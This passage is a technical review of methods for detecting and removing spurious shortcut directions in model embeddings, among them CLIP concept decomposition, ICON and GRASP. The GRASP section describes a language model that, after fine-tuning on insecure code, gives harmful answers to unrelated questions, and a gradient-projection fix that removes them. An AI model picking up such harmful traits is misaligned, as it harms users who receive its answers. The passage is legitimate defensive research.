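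Their simulations use d = 20, k = 4 and four environments, so the numerator is 64. With 200 examples per environment, the rate is 64/800 = 0.08, ignoring the unknown constant. If this error is spread evenly over the four directions, each is off by about 6°. With 2,000 examples per environment, each is off by about 2°. However, four environments can't span 16 spurious dimensions, which would take 17 environments, so the rate applies to this case only if the shortcut has some simpler structure.

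In the main model, the error is also proportional to 1/γ², provided that the environments differ in every spurious direction by an amount comparable to γ. Halving γ then requires four times as many examples to reach the same error, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

The evidence on real images is weaker. Zhou and colleagues compared two sets of Waterbirds data, one with a strong shared correlation and one without, and treated the second as more diverse. Worst-group accuracy for invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment, rose from 74% on the first set to 86% on the second. Ordinary training, which ignores environments, also rose from 68% to 84%, so most of the gain probably came from weakening the shortcut.

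### Possible to find but hard to compute

Even when the data are enough to determine the invariant subspace, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues start from a problem in which a label depends on a high-dimensional vector Z only through v·Z, where v is an unknown direction with few nonzero entries. They assume that searching through all candidates can find v from a moderate number of examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows at most as a power of the problem size) can.

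They then generate such data in each environment and append one spurious coordinate, W = μₑY + noise, whose link to the label Y differs between environments. The invariant subspace is the single direction v. Any fast algorithm that recovered v would also solve the problem assumed to be hard, so under that assumption no such algorithm exists. The construction needs only two environments.

The result depends on that assumption, which Zhou and colleagues motivate by known hard problems but do not derive from them. It also has little bearing on removing shortcuts. In the construction, W is easy to find because it is the one coordinate whose covariance with the label changes between environments. Finding the direction that predicts the label among the remaining features is hard, but it would be just as hard without a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues also list easier cases, such as shortcuts that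 visibly change correlations between environments, and consider Waterbirds and CelebA roughly of this kind.

### Structure in the embeddings alone

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts without any labels. Its null hypothesis is rotational invariance, meaning that rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged. A concept such as "water" should produce a preferred direction, which random noise lacks.

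The test has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the embedding matrix, UDVᵀ, and take the columns of U, which give each image's position along the main directions of variation. These columns all have the same scale, so unequal variances alone can't cause a rejection.
2. Calculate a statistic from U. One choice is kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. The other is the largest value of the Varimax criterion over all rotations, which is high when each image has a few large coordinates and many near zero.
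3. Rotate each row of U by its own random rotation and recalculate the statistic. Many repetitions give its distribution under the null hypothesis.
4. Compare the original value with that distribution to get a p-value.

Varimax rotates the axes to maximise the variance of the squared coordinates, summed over columns. For example, the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) have two 9s and two 0s as squared coordinates in each column. The variance of each column is 20.25, so the total is 40.5. After a 45° rotation, every squared coordinate is 4.5 and the total is zero. Maximising the total therefore lines the axes up with the data.

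For CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs, both statistics were far outside the null distribution. For embeddings of pure noise images, the p-values were 0.62 and 0.81. Unlike JSE's tests, this test gives one result for the whole embedding, so it can't show which directions represent concepts or which of those are spurious.

After the Varimax rotation R, the columns of VR are perpendicular concept directions, and the rows of UDR contain each image's loadings, or how much of each concept it has. Zhao and colleagues prove that this decomposition identifies the true concepts, up to order and sign, if the loadings are independent and heavy-tailed. Independence is doubtful here, because a shortcut is by definition a concept that occurs together with the task concept.

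The researchers still need text descriptions to decide which concepts to delete. For Waterbirds, they wrote descriptions that combine a bird type with a background and ranked them by similarity to each concept. They counted a concept as spurious if its top descriptions shared a background but named different birds. This didn't require background labels for the images, but someone had to suspect beforehand that the background was a shortcut.

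They split the embeddings into 50 concepts, set the loadings of the spurious ones to zero and rebuilt the embeddings. CLIP then classified each image by whether it was closer to the text "a landbird" or "a waterbird". Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding from all 50 concepts gave 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the spurious concepts. On CelebA, with glasses as the shortcut, the gain was less than one point.

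### Auditing many concepts at once

Someone who suspects thirty shortcuts needs to know which ones the network uses. Training a separate classifier for each concept is a poor way to find out, because any concept correlated with the outcome will seem important. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) instead measures how much of the variance in a layer's embedding each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome.

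ICON uses partial least squares to find the combination of embedding coordinates and the combination of concepts with the largest covariance. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. For each pair, it then adds the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight, and attributes to each concept only the extra variance it explains. ICON includes the outcome among the concepts and reports the remaining variance as unexplained.

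For example, suppose an embedding direction equals concept a exactly, and concept b has correlation 0.8 with a. On its own, b explains 64% of the variance in that direction. ICON enters a first, and since a explains all of the variance, ICON attributes none to b.

The rule is less convincing when the network uses both concepts. If the direction is 0.6a + 0.4b, ICON attributes about 94% of its variance to a and about 6% to b. The order depends on the concepts' covariances with the direction, which are 0.92 for a and 0.88 for b. If sampling error reversed that order, b would get 86% and a only 14%. Rane and colleagues describe the ordering as a convention for reducing false alarms, because the data can't determine which concept the shared variance belongs to.

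ICON does well as a screening tool. In simulations with known answers, its error in the last hidden layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives, and it levelled off at about 250 annotated examples. In a skin-cancer experiment, the audited network was trained without any images containing a microscope-lens artefact, then tested on images in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma was as high as 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% importance in the last two layers, while a separate linear classifier gave it up to 12%. For networks trained with the artefact in a growing share of melanoma images, the importance ICON gave it rose from about 0% to 43%.

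A network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. As an independent check, Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance.

ICON doesn't remove anything, and it requires labels for every candidate concept in the audit set. A JSE user could use it to decide which shortcuts are worth removing. It can't identify a shortcut that isn't among the candidates, although a large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing or encoded nonlinearly.

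### Signals from training

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the shortcut in the weights. Its method, GRASP, is for language models that pick up an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

They assume that the unwanted trait pushes a weight matrix in the same direction in every training example, while a varied task pushes it in many directions. The strongest direction in the total update, given by its top singular vectors u and v, should then be the trait. With unlimited examples, they prove that the alignment between the estimated and true directions is at least

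1 − 2M / (S√r)

where M is the size of the average task update, S is the size of the trait's push, and r is the number of about equally strong directions in the task update. If S is five times M and r is 16, the alignment is at least 0.9. If S equals M and r is 1, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing.

GRASP then discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again, removing the component along uvᵀ from every gradient. This prevents new reliance on the trait without deleting what the model learned before fine-tuning. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the share of coherent answers that were harmful fell from 4.0% to zero, while the score on the coding task fell from 93.9% to 92.3%. When the same procedure used a direction estimated from labelled answers, 3.3% of coherent answers were still harmful after two passes through the data.

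The main risk is that every update has a strongest direction, whether or not it is spurious. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that their theorem should give no guarantee when its assumptions fail, but the algorithm would still block the strongest direction. They recommend inspecting it first, which brings back the need for human judgement. For a simple task, such as separating two kinds of bird, r might also be too small for the method to work.

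*Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns the subspace to delete together with the classifier. Its method, SeLop, keeps CLIP frozen and projects 32 directions out of the image features in each of CLIP's last 12 layers. These directions are trained to minimise cross-entropy on real and fake faces, without labels for shortcuts such as identity or background.

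The loss would rise if the projection removed real signs of forgery, as the SeLop paper argues, but it would also rise if the projection removed a shortcut that works on the training data. In Waterbirds, deleting the background makes the training labels harder to predict, so this objective gives no reason to delete it. SeLop should therefore be better at removing irrelevant variation than at removing a predictive shortcut.

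The method generalises well. After training on one collection of faces, it achieved an average AUC (the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real face) of 0.902 on five others, against 0.896 for the best earlier method. Classifiers given only the deleted directions did much worse, scoring 0.54 on two of the collections, so those directions contain little information about forgery that transfers to new data. A test on the original collection would better show whether they are shortcuts, because a shortcut, unlike irrelevant variation, should predict the label there.

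### What each approach requires

| | Data besides y_mt | Test or criterion | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | y_sp for the same examples | Two tests on the loss for each direction | Approximate 5% error rate per test; a valid split needs orthogonality and other assumptions |
| ISR-Mean | At least d_s + 1 environments | Class means differ between environments | Exact with unlimited data in a linear Gaussian model |
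| ISR-Cov | Two environments | Class covariances differ between environments | Exact with unlimited data in the same model |
| Zhou and colleagues' analysis | Environments that differ in every spurious direction | Relation to the label is the same everywhere | Error rate k(d − k)/(n\|E\|), perhaps not reachable by a fast algorithm |
| CLIP decomposition | Text descriptions; no image labels | One test for preferred directions, then a ranking of texts | Finds concepts if loadings are independent and heavy-tailed; none for which are spurious |
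| ICON | Labels for all candidate concepts on a few hundred examples | Share of variance, with overlap credited to the strongest concept | None for finding the concepts a network uses |
| GRASP | None | Strongest direction in the fine-tuning update | Error bound if the trait dominates and the task is varied |
| SeLop | None | Training loss | None |

JSE's tests could also check directions found by other methods. A user could take a background direction from ISR or the CLIP decomposition and run the constant-guess and label-comparison tests on it, using a validation set with both bird and background labels. The training images would then need no background labels. This has not been tried in any of these papers, and the tests would still accept a direction that mixes some bird information with the background.
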